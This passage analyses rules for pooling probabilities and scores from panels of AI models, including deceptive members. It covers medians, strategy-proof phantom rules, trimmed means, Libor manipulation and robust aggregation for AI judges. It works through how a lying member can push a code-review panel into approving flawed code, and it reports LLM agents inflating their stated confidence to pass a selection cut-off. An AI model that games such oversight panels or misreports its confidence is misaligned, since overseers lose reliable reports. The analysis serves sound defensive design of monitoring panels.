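In the best-known early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 yes-or-no questions from a public forecasting tournament to twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The tournament ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They asked each model three times and took the median of all the answers to each question. When a model answered only "yes" or "no", they recorded 99 or 1 percent, which had the same effect as clipping.

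The AI crowd's Brier score was 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the tournament's 925 human forecasters. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The difference between the two crowds was not statistically significant, but with 31 questions the study could rule out only differences of more than about 0.08. The AI crowd did worse than its best member, GPT-4, which scored 0.15, but better than nine of its twelve members.

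The models also shared a bias that no method of averaging could have removed. Their forecasts averaged 57 percent, but only 14 of the 31 events (45 percent) happened.

The September 2026 study by Peng and colleagues is much larger and covers newer models. It uses ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about events that haven't happened yet. Its 16 overlapping groups contain 70 forecasters in all and yielded 1,121 pairs of weaker forecasters. Members of each group answered the same questions, with between 1,006 and 2,969 questions per group. The "learned" rules in the table fit a weight for each member on half the questions, and every rule is scored on the other half. The last row is a version of Chen and colleagues' rule with a multiplier of 0.56. All figures are percentages of pairs.

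| Rule | At least as good as the group's best model | Within 5% of its Brier score | At least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pooling | 28.1 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Learned log-odds pooling | 7.5 | 41.7 | 91.2 |
| Plain average | 6.2 | 30.8 | 65.7 |
| Plain logarithmic pool | 4.6 | 33.5 | 61.5 |
| Worst-case log-odds rule | 3.9 | 31.3 | 54.0 |

The rules that need no past data performed about equally well. The plain average matched the best model slightly more often than the logarithmic pool did, while the logarithmic pool came close to the best model slightly more often. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee did no better than either, which isn't surprising, since real questions don't have to resemble the worst case.

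Much of the large lead of learned linear pooling probably comes from the fact that its fitted weights don't have to add up to 1, rather than from averaging probabilities instead of log-odds. In one group, the best linear pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, with weights of 0.45 and 0.23. If both models reported 0.60, the rule would return 0.41, which in effect corrects for their tendency to say "yes" too readily. The log-odds rule can't make this correction, because its weights can only move a forecast towards 0.5 or away from it. For the same pair, its learned weights were 0.40 and 0.41, which turn two reports of 0.60 into 0.58.

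The other groups fit this explanation. In seven of the 16, most of them made up of newer models, the best linear pair's weights add up to roughly 1, so the rule hardly shrinks the forecasts. In six of those seven, either both learned rules found a pair that matched the best model or neither did. The linear weights add up to about 0.8 or less in the other nine groups, and in four of those only one rule found such a pair. The gap between the rules also varies by subject. On finance questions, learned linear pooling matched the best model with 82 percent of pairs and learned log-odds pooling with 11 percent, but on politics the figures were 22 and 17 percent. Even the best models in the finance groups scored between 0.210 and 0.247, hardly better than always answering 0.5.

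Correcting bias explains only part of the benefit of combining forecasts, though. When Peng and colleagues recalibrated the weaker models one at a time, using a method that can correct this kind of bias, the best single model matched the best pair in only two of the 16 groups.

Adding more members didn't help much. With learned linear pooling, some combination of two members matched the best model in 11 groups, some combination of three did so in 12, and some combination of four or five did so in 11. With learned log-odds pooling, the count rose from 8 groups with two members to 11 with three, then stopped improving.

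Peng and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Igor Douven that combined forecasts from fifteen models. Aggregators trained on past questions, including a neural network, beat both the individual models and the classical pooling rules, and much of the gain came from taking into account how much the models disagreed. Such an aggregator could suit an honest panel, but it would be harder to work out how a deceptive member could distort its forecasts.

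### What a median gives up

There is little evidence that the median loses accuracy when everyone is honest, although one would expect some loss because it ignores how far the extreme reports lie from the middle. Schoenegger and colleagues scored only the median, so their results don't show whether an average would have done better. Peng and colleagues included the median for combinations of three to five models, but no rule without learned weights improved steadily as models were added.

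Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared the median and the mean directly. They asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs, and the median was consistently more accurate. But as with Galton's ox, one wild guess can distort a mean of weights or prices far more than a mean of probabilities.

The best pooling rule depends on the panel, as a small calculation shows. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a flaw, and each of five members sees evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. An honest member reports 0.7 or 0.3. In the first column of the table, the members' evidence is independent. In the second, they all see the same evidence. In the third, the evidence is independent again, but one member knows the truth and reports 0.99 for the wrong answer. The figures are expected Brier scores, so lower is better, and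 a single honest member scores 0.210.

| Rule | Independent evidence | Same evidence | Independent evidence, one liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.291 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.431 |
| Multiplied odds | 0.121 | 0.292 | 0.855 |
| Median | 0.155 | 0.210 | 0.229 |

On this honest panel the median beats both kinds of averaging. It reports 0.7 whenever at least three members do, while the averages move towards 0.5, which is too cautious when the evidence is independent. But the median cannot do as well as multiplying the odds, and it cannot follow one member that knows more than the rest. In profile B it reports 0.45, for a Brier score of 0.303, and misses the flaw.

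The forecasting studies can't show how to weigh these losses against the risk of a liar, because none of their forecasters was trying to mislead. In the table, when the panel includes one liar, multiplying odds goes from the best rule to by far the worst, and only the median still scores better than always answering 0.5.

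## Medians, and rules under which exaggeration does not pay

Suppose a member of the code panel estimates the probability of a flaw at 0.40 and chooses its report to bring the panel's result as close to that estimate as possible. The other four members report 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. If it reports 0.40, the average is 0.50, but if it reports 0, the average is 0.42, so it does best by reporting 0.

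The other members have the same incentive to exaggerate. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi, 2024) describes this incentive in a society that pools its members' beliefs and then invests based on the result. If all five members exaggerate as much as is useful, the two that want a lower result report 0, the two that want a higher one report 1, and the middle member reports 0.50. The average is still 0.50, but four of the five reports no longer match the members' beliefs.

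Under the median, the first member gains nothing by reporting 0 instead of 0.40. Both reports are below 0.50, so the median is 0.50 either way. The member can move the median only by reporting more than 0.50, which takes the result further from 0.40. Given the other four reports, the median is the point between 0.50 and 0.55 closest to the member's own report, so an honest report gets the member the best result available to it.

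### Which rules are strategy-proof

This argument assumes that members have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each member has a favourite result, its peak, and prefers the nearer of any two results on the same side of that peak. A member with a peak at 0.40 must prefer 0.50 to 0.60, but it may rank 0.30 above or below 0.60. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that members may have any preferences.

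Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, credits the economist Duncan Black with showing in 1948 that the median is strategy-proof under these preferences. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, went further and described every rule that is. Suppose n members each report a peak between 0 and 1, and the rule uses only these reports and treats members equally. It is strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences exactly when there are n + 1 fixed numbers α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ such that

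result = median(r₁, …, rₙ, α₀, …, αₙ).

The fixed numbers are called phantoms because they act like extra members that always report the same thing. The reports and phantoms together make 2n + 1 numbers, so there is always a middle one. On a panel of five, three phantoms at 0 and three at 1 cancel out and leave the ordinary median. With one phantom at 0 and five at 1, the middle number is the highest report, so any one member can raise the alarm.

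Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, explain why no other rules qualify. If a member's report is below the result, lowering it to 0 can't change the result, because otherwise some member with that peak would gain by exaggerating. Likewise, a report above the result can be raised to 1 without changing the result. The rule's results when everyone reports 0 or 1 therefore determine its results in every other case. If the rule treats members equally, those results depend only on the number of 1s, which can be anything from 0 to n, and the n + 1 results are the phantoms.

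Averaging isn't on Moulin's list, and neither is averaging after discarding the extremes, so exaggeration can pay under both.

### Evenly spaced phantoms

The ordinary median can fail to reflect the views of a large minority. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which 100 people want to spend a whole budget on one project, 99 want to spend it all on another, and the median gives everything to the first.

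Spacing the phantoms evenly avoids this. For a panel of five, they are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If three members report 1 and two report 0, the eleven numbers in order are

0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, **0.6**, 0.8, 1, 1, 1, 1,

and the middle one is 0.6, which is the share of members that said yes. The same happens on a panel of any size. If k of the n members report 1 and the rest report 0, the phantom at k/n has n − k zeros and k smaller phantoms below it, which makes n numbers, and there are n above it too. Freeman and colleagues prove that for two outcomes this is the only continuous, strategy-proof rule that treats members equally and returns the yes-share on all-or-nothing reports.

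The rule also gives the result that averaging would reach if every member exaggerated as much as was useful. But members don't need to guess what the others will do, and the panel keeps their honest probabilities.

Strategy-proof rules can give a result that differs from the average of the honest reports. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (De Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two voters whose ideal shares for a project are 1 and 0.5. The average is 0.75, but the second voter can bring it down to 0.5 by reporting 0. The median of the two reports and phantoms at 0, 0.5 and 1 is 0.5 even when both voters are honest. This gap of 0.25 from the average is the largest possible for two outcomes under evenly spaced phantoms, and no comparable strategy-proof rule has a smaller worst case.

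### Three or more outcomes

Suppose three reviewers give probabilities that a change is clean, has a minor flaw or has a serious one.

| | Clean | Minor | Serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Reviewer 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Separate medians | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Medians rescaled | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 1 |

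The separate medians add up to 1.10, so they aren't probabilities. Dividing them by 1.10 makes them add up to 1, but it also makes lying worthwhile again. If reviewer 3 reports 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 instead of its real view, the rescaled result becomes 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The gaps between the result and reviewer 3's real probabilities add up to 0.69 when it is honest and 0.67 when it lies, so lying brings the result slightly closer to its real view. By overstating the chance of a minor flaw, it lowers the figure for "clean", which it couldn't affect directly.

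No formula avoids this if members' preferences are varied enough. Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, assumes only that preferences are continuous and convex, which roughly means that a compromise between two results is never worse than both. Zhou proves that every strategy-proof rule is then a dictatorship if the decision has more than one dimension. Probabilities for three outcomes already have two dimensions, because any two of them determine the third.

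A similar problem arises when AI systems are trained on the combined preferences of several human labellers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one strategic labeller can make an existing method's results almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about something no labeller cares about. But with k labellers, any fully strategy-proof method can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the possible average satisfaction. The paper's own method takes a median for each feature separately and is approximately strategy-proof. It assumes that the system's behaviour can vary on each feature independently of the others, which isn't true of probabilities, because raising one means lowering another.

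There are two known ways to keep the median's protection for probabilities. Each assumes more about what members want.

### Ordered outcomes

Outcomes such as clean, minor and serious have a natural order. *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) considers decisions that depend on how likely the outcome is to pass some point in such an order, for example whether a volcanic eruption will exceed a certain size. It calls a rule level-strategyproof if no member can bring the panel's probability that the outcome is at or below a cut-off closer to its own by misreporting. This must hold for every cut-off, so it doesn't matter whether members know which one the decision will depend on.

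The simplest rule of this kind is the middlemost cumulative, which takes the median of the reviewers' cumulative probabilities at each cut-off. Their probabilities of "clean" are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.20, with a median of 0.60. Their probabilities of "clean or minor" are 1, 0.80 and 0.50, with a median of 0.80. The panel's probabilities are therefore 0.60 for clean, 0.20 for minor and 0.20 for serious. These always add up to 1, because no reviewer's cumulative probability falls from one cut-off to the next, and every reviewer's equals 1 at the last cut-off.

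The proportional cumulative does the same with evenly spaced phantoms. For three reviewers, these are at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the ones at 0 and 1 cancel out. The result is 0.60 for clean, 0.07 for minor and 0.33 for serious.

Certainty preservation means that if every member gives an event zero probability, so does the panel. Plausibility preservation means that if every member gives some range of the ordered outcomes a positive probability, so does the panel. Laraki and Varloot show that the only level-strategyproof rules that satisfy both and treat members equally are those that always take the k-th smallest report at each cut-off, for some fixed k. The middlemost cumulative takes the middle report. Taking the lowest would be the most cautious choice for "clean", since the panel's probability of "clean" would then be the lowest any member gave.

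The proportional cumulative is the only level-strategyproof rule that, when each member is certain of a single outcome, gives every outcome a probability equal to the share of members who are certain of it. If two members are certain that a change is clean and the third is certain that it has a minor flaw, the rule gives "clean" a probability of 2/3 and "minor flaw" 1/3, whereas the middlemost cumulative gives "clean" a probability of 1.

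But the proportional cumulative violates plausibility preservation. Suppose three reviewers report (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The pooled cumulative probability is 1/3 at both cut-offs, so the panel gives a minor flaw zero probability although every reviewer gave it at least 0.1. This does no harm if the panel only needs to know whether severity passes some point, but the rule would be a bad basis for choosing which kind of flaw to look for.

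Both rules also prevent a manipulation that was possible under logarithmic pooling. There, a liar could lower the panel's probability of a flaw by changing how it divided its own probability of a flaw between "minor" and "serious". This fails under both rules because the panel's probability of "clean" depends only on the members' probabilities of "clean".

### Outcomes without an order

Some sets of outcomes, such as the files that might contain a bug, have no natural order and no obvious cut-off. Freeman and colleagues designed their rules for dividing a budget between projects, but they note that the rules could also pool probabilities. They assume that a member's dissatisfaction is the sum of the gaps between its figures and the result, as in the calculation for reviewer 3.

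Their moving-phantom rules take a median for each outcome, using the same phantoms for every outcome. The phantoms start at 0 and rise until the medians add up to 1. In the version they call independent markets, the phantoms for three members are 0, t, 2t and 3t, capped at 1, where t increases from 0. For the three reviewers, the medians add up to 1 when t is 0.233, which gives 0.467 for clean, 0.300 for minor and 0.233 for serious.

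A member can't gain by influencing where the phantoms stop. The proof has two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay fixed while the member changes its report. As with any fixed phantoms, any median that moves must move away from the member's real view. In the second, the phantoms shift to restore the total. This may help the member, but by no more than the first step hurt it.

When reviewer 3 reports 0.40 for "minor" and 0.40 for "serious", the first step raises the result for "minor" from 0.30 to 0.40, which adds 0.10 to reviewer 3's dissatisfaction. The phantoms then fall to t = 0.20, which moves the result for "clean" 0.067 closer to reviewer 3's view and the result for "serious" 0.033 further away. The lie that worked against rescaled medians therefore leaves reviewer 3 worse off here, raising its total dissatisfaction from 0.53 to 0.60.

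The guarantee depends on adding up the gaps with equal weight. Suppose reviewer 3 cares only about raising the probability of a serious flaw to 0.50. If it reports 1 for serious and 0 for the rest, the result for serious rises from 0.233 to 0.25. The gain is small, but a security reviewer might well have such preferences.

Moving-phantom rules have other drawbacks. *Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 proof by Brandt and colleagues that no strategy-proof rule can both give each outcome its share of the members when every member backs a single outcome, and always avoid results that could be improved for one member without hurting another. The 2026 paper's own rule, UtilProp, gives the highest total satisfaction in every case among moving-phantom rules that return those shares. De Berg and colleagues found strategy-proof rules outside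 the moving-phantom family, but these get no closer to the average in the worst case. With three outcomes, every continuous strategy-proof rule that treats all members alike and all outcomes alike can differ from the average by 1/3 on a single outcome.

A panel with three ordered outcomes should probably use a level-strategyproof rule, because Laraki and Varloot find that any such rule is also strategy-proof in Freeman and colleagues' sense. With four or more outcomes, only a dictatorship has both properties and preserves certainty, so the choice between the two properties depends on which kind of preference the panel's members are more likely to have.

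### What one saboteur can do to a median

None of these theorems rules out sabotage. The liar in profile A wants the lowest possible result, so its peak is 0, and in Moulin's theorem a report of 0 counts as truthful.

The damage from the report of 0 depends on the other members' reports. Replacing one honest report with 0 lowers the median at most to the next report down, so the effect is tiny if the middle reports are close together and large if they are far apart. In each row of the table, the deceptive member replaces its own report, the last of the five, with 0.

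| Honest reports | Average | Median | Median with evenly spaced phantoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.51 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.15 | 0.55 → 0.40 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.58 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.60 → 0.40 |

In the first row, profile A, the lie doesn't change either median. In the last row, it moves the ordinary median by 0.80, four times as much as any one member could move the average. If the other four reports were 0, 0, 1 and 1, the fifth member could set the median to any value from 0 to 1. The ordinary median is therefore the worst of the three rules in the table at limiting one member's influence, although it is strategy-proof and the average isn't.

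Evenly spaced phantoms fix this. A member can move the result only between two neighbouring numbers among the other reports and the phantoms, and these are never more than 1/n apart. On a panel of five, this limits each member's influence to 0.20, the same as under averaging.

The ordinary median resists a liar better in typical cases than in the worst case. Suppose n is odd and the n honest reports, including the one the liar replaces, fall at random over a range of width w. Replacing one with 0 then lowers the median by w/(2n) on average. For five members reporting between 0.55 and 0.65, the median falls by 0.01 and the average by 0.12. If the reports range over the whole scale from 0 to 1, both fall by 0.10. AI models tend to agree closely, which favours the median, but a liar can wait for a case on which they disagree.

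### When only the threshold matters

The median is at least a threshold t exactly when a majority of members report t or more. Comparing the median with t is therefore the same as a majority vote on whether the probability is at least t. The panel can change t later without asking its members again, but each decision has the strengths and weaknesses of a majority vote.

With evenly spaced phantoms, the result reaches t when at least a share t of the members report t or more. At a threshold of 0.5, a panel with an odd number of members makes the same decisions as under the ordinary median, so the smaller influence shown in the table prevents no wrong decisions there. The two rules differ at other thresholds. If a panel of five orders a review when the result reaches 0.20, one member reporting 0.20 or more is enough to trigger it, whereas the ordinary median needs three.

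Many members may care only about which side of the threshold the result falls on. Laraki and Varloot's definition of single-peaked preferences covers this case, because it allows a member to be indifferent between results on the same side. The theorem then guarantees that such a member can't do better than to report its own estimate if that estimate is on the side it wants. For example, if a change is approved when the result is below 0.5, a member that believes 0.30 and wants approval has no reason to report 0.

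If the member's estimate is on the other side of the threshold, the theorem gives it no reason to be honest. A member that believes 0.60 and wants approval must report less than 0.5 to have any chance, but 0.49 works as well as 0. This makes the lie harder to spot than under averaging, where the liar in profile A had to report less than 0.10. In profile A itself, no report would have won approval under the median. Keeping the threshold secret would give the liar a reason to report something more extreme, but would not stop it from lying.

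AI models have overstated their confidence to get past a cut-off. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of six agents where the two that stated the highest confidence were selected. When the agents learned that being selected would benefit them, they raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average, and 95.8 percent of those that could cross the cut-off by exaggerating did so. Adding a penalty based on the Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent of those that could cross this way still did.

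The penalty didn't stop them because it grows with the square of the lie, while an agent gets the full benefit as soon as it crosses the cut-off. If selection brings a benefit b and the penalty has weight η, an agent gains from a lie of size d that gets it selected whenever b is greater than ηd². With a weight of 1, an agent can gain even a benefit of 0.01 by shifting its report by just under 0.10 and still come out ahead. A heavier penalty shortens that distance, but an agent close enough to the cut-off still gains by lying.

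## Discarding extreme reports, in theory and on panels of AI judges

Another way to limit exaggeration is to discard the most extreme reports and average the rest. The k-trimmed mean leaves out the k highest and k lowest reports. If k is 0, the trimmed mean is the plain average. On a panel of five, k = 1 leaves three reports to average, and k = 2 leaves only the median.

In profile A, trimming one report from each end removes the liar's 0.01 and an honest member's 0.65. The other three average 0.583 and the median is 0.60, so the panel blocks the change under either rule. In profile B, trimming removes a 0.40 and the 0.98 from the only member that found the flaw. The trimmed mean and the median are both 0.45, so the panel approves faulty code. On these two profiles, trimming leads to the same decisions as a majority vote.

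### How many liars each rule can withstand

If reports have no upper or lower limit, one extreme report can move an average arbitrarily far, so the average of n reports has a breakdown point of 1/n. A k-trimmed mean drops the k highest and k lowest reports, but k + 1 extreme reports at the same end leave one in, so its breakdown point is (k + 1)/n. Liars can move the median of an odd-sized panel arbitrarily far only if they hold a majority, or at least (n + 1)/2 of its n seats.

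Probabilities can't go beyond 0 and 1, and this changes the comparison. The table shows three measures for a panel of five.

| Rule | Liars needed to move an unlimited result anywhere | Liars needed to force a probability to 0 | Most that one member can move a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The median is the safest rule by the first measure but the least safe by the other two. Trimming ranks second on all three. The first measure matters for estimates such as prices or repair times, and the other two matter for probabilities.

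The trimmed mean also has a guarantee that holds on any scale. If at most k members lie, the result falls between the lowest and highest honest reports. Any lie below all the honest reports is among the k lowest and is discarded, as is any lie above them all. So if the honest members are all on the same side of the threshold, k liars can't change the decision. This is why the lie fails in profile A, where the honest reports run from 0.55 to 0.65. The guarantee also holds in profile B, but it doesn't help there, because 0.45 is between the honest reports of 0.40 and 0.98.

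One deceptive member can still change the decision if the honest members' reports fall on both sides of the threshold. Suppose four honest members report 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.70, and the deceptive member's actual estimate is 0.60. If it reports 0.60, the trimmed mean is 0.55 and the panel blocks the change. If it reports 0 instead, the rule discards the 0 and the 0.70, the remaining three reports average 0.483, and the change passes.

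In this case, trimming lets the liar succeed with a less extreme report. Any report below 0.45 is enough, whereas plain averaging would require one below 0.35.

### Why a discarded report still counts

In that example, the rule discarded the liar's report, but the panel still got the wrong result. The liar's 0 replaced 0.40 as the lowest report, so the rule kept the 0.40 and discarded the highest report, 0.70.

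With k = 1, a member of a panel of five can move the result by up to a third of the gap between the lowest and highest of the other reports. This is 0.10 in the example and 0.033 in profile A. A member that wants the result closer to its own view can therefore still gain by exaggerating, as Moulin's theorem implies. But exaggerating further has no effect once its report is the most extreme.

The best-known example of a manipulated trimmed mean is Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars referred to it or to related rates. Every business day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The calculation agent discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. Euribor, the equivalent for the euro, discarded 15 percent at each end. In 2012 a US regulator fined Barclays $200 million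 for attempted manipulation and false reporting of both rates, and UBS settled for $1.5 billion.

Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2012) point out in *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* that a single bank can still move a trimmed rate, contrary to a common belief. In their example, the Australian dollar panel of 29 June 2012 had seven banks, and the rate was the average of the five answers left after the highest and lowest were discarded. If the lowest bank had matched the highest, an answer of 4.03 percent would have replaced one of 3.99 percent among those five, raising the rate by 0.8 basis points (0.008 percentage points).

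They repeated this kind of calculation for submissions from January 2005 to June 2012. The table gives the average effect in basis points and the size of each panel at the end of that period.

| Benchmark | Banks | One bank manipulates | Three banks collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

These changes are small, but the honest differences between banks were small too, with the highest and lowest submissions typically only 12 to 16 basis points apart. Deutsche Bank calculated in 2008 that it could make or lose 68 million euros for each basis point. Trimming had limited each bank's influence, but not enough to stop manipulation from being worthwhile.

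Eisl and colleagues also tried other rules on the same submissions. The plain average was the easiest to manipulate. Taking the median reduced one bank's effect by about a third compared with the trimmed mean. In the worst case, a median gives one member more influence than a trimmed mean does, but in this data the middle submissions were usually close together. Picking one submission at random gave one bank about the same average effect as the trimmed mean did, but made the rate more volatile.

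The submissions alone gave little evidence of who was lying. Banks differ in how creditworthy they are and how badly they need cash, so honest answers differ too. On the two Libor panels, most banks submitted rates outside the counted range about half the time, and they regularly switched between being above and below it. Investigators relied on emails and phone calls instead.

Collusion is also a problem, because the trimmed mean's guarantee fails when there are more liars than reports discarded at each end. *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (University of Amsterdam, 2017) says that researchers at the university and the German institute DIW Berlin showed that whole groups of major banks could have colluded, and that Libor and Euribor remained vulnerable even after reform.

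### The best rule for a known number of liars

Guo and Kong prove that trimming is the best possible rule in one setting. They treat the choice of a rule as a game in which the rule-maker picks a rule, and then an imaginary opponent called nature picks the situation in which that rule does worst.

Each member of the panel reports yes or no. The honest members are all equally accurate, but nature can correlate their errors in any way and also controls what the k liars report.

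The rule-maker tries to keep the worst-case regret low. Regret is the rule's expected loss minus the expected loss of an ideal observer who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are correlated. Judging rules by worst-case loss alone wouldn't work, because every rule does badly if the honest members know nothing.

The first result is for absolute loss, the distance between the panel's answer and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no). As long as the share of liars isn't too large, the k-trimmed mean has the lowest worst-case regret of any rule. To prove this, Guo and Kong construct a situation in which every rule has at least a certain amount of regret, then show that the trimmed mean's regret is at most that amount in every situation.

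To apply the construction to a panel of five, suppose half of all code changes have a flaw, the four honest members are each right 70 percent of the time, and the liar always votes for the wrong answer.

| Truth | Honest votes for "flaw" | How often | Liar's vote | Total votes for "flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 4 | 60% | no flaw | 4 |
| Flaw | 1 | 40% | no flaw | 1 |
| Clean | 3 | 40% | flaw | 4 |
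| Clean | 0 | 60% | flaw | 1 |

The ideal observer sees only the honest votes and is never wrong, because four or one honest votes mean the code has a flaw, and three or none mean it is clean. The panel sees a total of four or one. The code has a flaw in only 60 percent of cases when the total is four, and is clean in only 60 percent when the total is one, so no rule can have an expected loss below 0.40 on this evidence.

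The trimmed mean turns four votes into an answer of 1 and one vote into an answer of 0, so its loss is exactly 0.40. The plain average has a worst-case regret of 0.44. Trimming two votes from each end, which amounts to majority voting, raises the worst-case regret to 0.50, because flawed code can then lose many votes by three to two. Discarding too many reports can therefore be as harmful as discarding too few, and the panel needs a reasonable estimate of k. According to Guo and Kong, the harm from a wrong estimate is roughly proportional to the size of the error.

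If honest members are wrong with probability e and a share γ of the panel are liars, the trimmed mean's worst-case regret is

e(1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ).

Only the share of liars matters, not the number of members. The next table again assumes that honest members are right 70 percent of the time and that half of all changes have a flaw. The last column is for squared loss, the measure behind the Brier score, and uses the best rule for that measure.

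| Share of liars | Regret, absolute loss | Regret, squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.317 | 0.216 |
| 10% | 0.338 | 0.224 |
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.240 |
| 28.6% | 0.500 | 0.250 |

At a share of 2/7, or 28.6 percent, the panel is no better than guessing, as with a large majority vote. Beyond that share, the best rule under absolute loss is to ignore the reports and always give the same answer.

Under squared loss, the trimmed mean is too extreme. In the worst case above, when four of the five judges vote that there is a flaw, the chance of one is 60 percent. The panel should therefore report 0.60, but the trimmed mean gives 1. The best rule's output is constant up to k votes, rises in a straight line between k and n − k votes, and is constant again from n − k votes.

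| Votes for "flaw" out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean (k = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Best rule under squared loss | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The S-shaped rule requires knowing how common flaws are and how accurate the panel's honest members are. Guo and Kong prove that when neither is known, always answering 0.5 is optimal. When only the frequency of flaws is known, the panel should report that frequency and ignore its members' judgments. The trimmed mean can be calculated without either number, although both determine how many liars it can tolerate.

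These results are very pessimistic because they assume a worst-case pattern of honest votes, which real honest members are unlikely to produce. If the honest members' errors were independent, a majority vote of the same five members would be right 65 percent of the time despite the liar.

A panel that has to approve or block a change can't answer with a probability such as 0.67. For such decisions, Guo and Kong prove that the best rule is to discard k votes from each side and follow one of the remaining votes at random. If k is 1 and the panel has three votes for "flaw" and two against, two votes for and one against remain, so the panel blocks the change with probability 2/3.

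With more than two options, the panel removes k votes from each option. Suppose ten members vote to approve, five to revise and two to block, and three members may be liars. Removing three votes from each option leaves seven for approval, two for revision and none for blocking, so the panel approves with probability 7/9 and revises with probability 2/9. Because the rule is randomised, identical reports can lead to different decisions, which is a drawback.

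Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers that each decided whether a picture belonged to a category such as cats. They trained each classifier on 20,000 images chosen at random from the 50,000 available, then added adversaries. When the adversaries always opposed the honest majority, the S-shaped rule had the lowest regret under squared loss. Majority voting came close, because the honest classifiers were right about 85 percent of the time and rarely split evenly. Averaging did well against a few adversaries but quickly got worse as their number grew. When a few adversaries voted at random instead, averaging did slightly better than the S-shaped rule, which was too cautious.

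### Why the proof doesn't cover probabilities

These guarantees depend on yes-or-no reports from equally accurate members. Guo and Kong also show what can happen when members report probabilities and some know much more than others. Suppose one honest member knows whether the code has a flaw, and the rest know nothing and report 0.5. The informed member reports 1 if there is a flaw and 0 if there isn't, and a single liar reports the opposite.

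In both cases, one member reports 0, one reports 1 and the rest report 0.5. If the panel can't tell in advance which member to trust, no rule can distinguish the two cases, and the best a rule can do is answer 0.5. Adding uninformed members doesn't help. With m possible answers instead of two, m − 1 liars are enough to make the panel's reports useless in the same way.

Profile B comes close to this situation, because one member knows far more than the others. A rule that follows the lone 0.98 there must also follow a liar who reports 0.98 about clean code. Guo and Kong quantify this dependence as how far k members could change the ideal observer's answer if their reports were different. Under squared loss, a panel can keep its regret below the square of that number. A panel whose members all have similar information is therefore easier to protect than one that depends on a single expert.

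The code panel could turn its probabilities into votes before trimming. The reports would then have the right form, but the members would still have to be about equally accurate, and the votes would no longer show each member's confidence level.

### Scores for several qualities at once

AI judges often score an answer on several qualities, such as correctness and clarity. Each judge's report is then a point in a space with one dimension per quality. A panel can take the median score for each quality separately, or use the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. With only one quality, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

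Suppose two honest judges give (2, 3) and (3, 2) on scales from 0 to 5, and a dishonest one gives (5, 5). The average is (3.33, 3.33), and taking the median on each scale separately gives (3, 3). The geometric median is about (2.79, 2.79), the closest of the three to the honest judges' average of (2.5, 2.5). In effect, each report pulls on the geometric median with the same force however far away it is, so a score of (100, 100) would not have moved it further.

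A computer can find the geometric median by starting from the average, then repeatedly weighting each judge's report by the inverse of its distance from the current result and averaging again until the result settles. Like the median, the geometric median withstands wild reports from any minority of judges, which means one judge on a panel of three.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, tested this rule on panels of three AI judges. They drew the panels from 13 models with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters and used three sets of answers that already had reference scores. They then replaced individual scores at random, at rates of up to 50 percent, in four ways:

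- setting every quality to zero, as happens when software can't read a judge's output,
- reversing the score, so that good answers looked bad,
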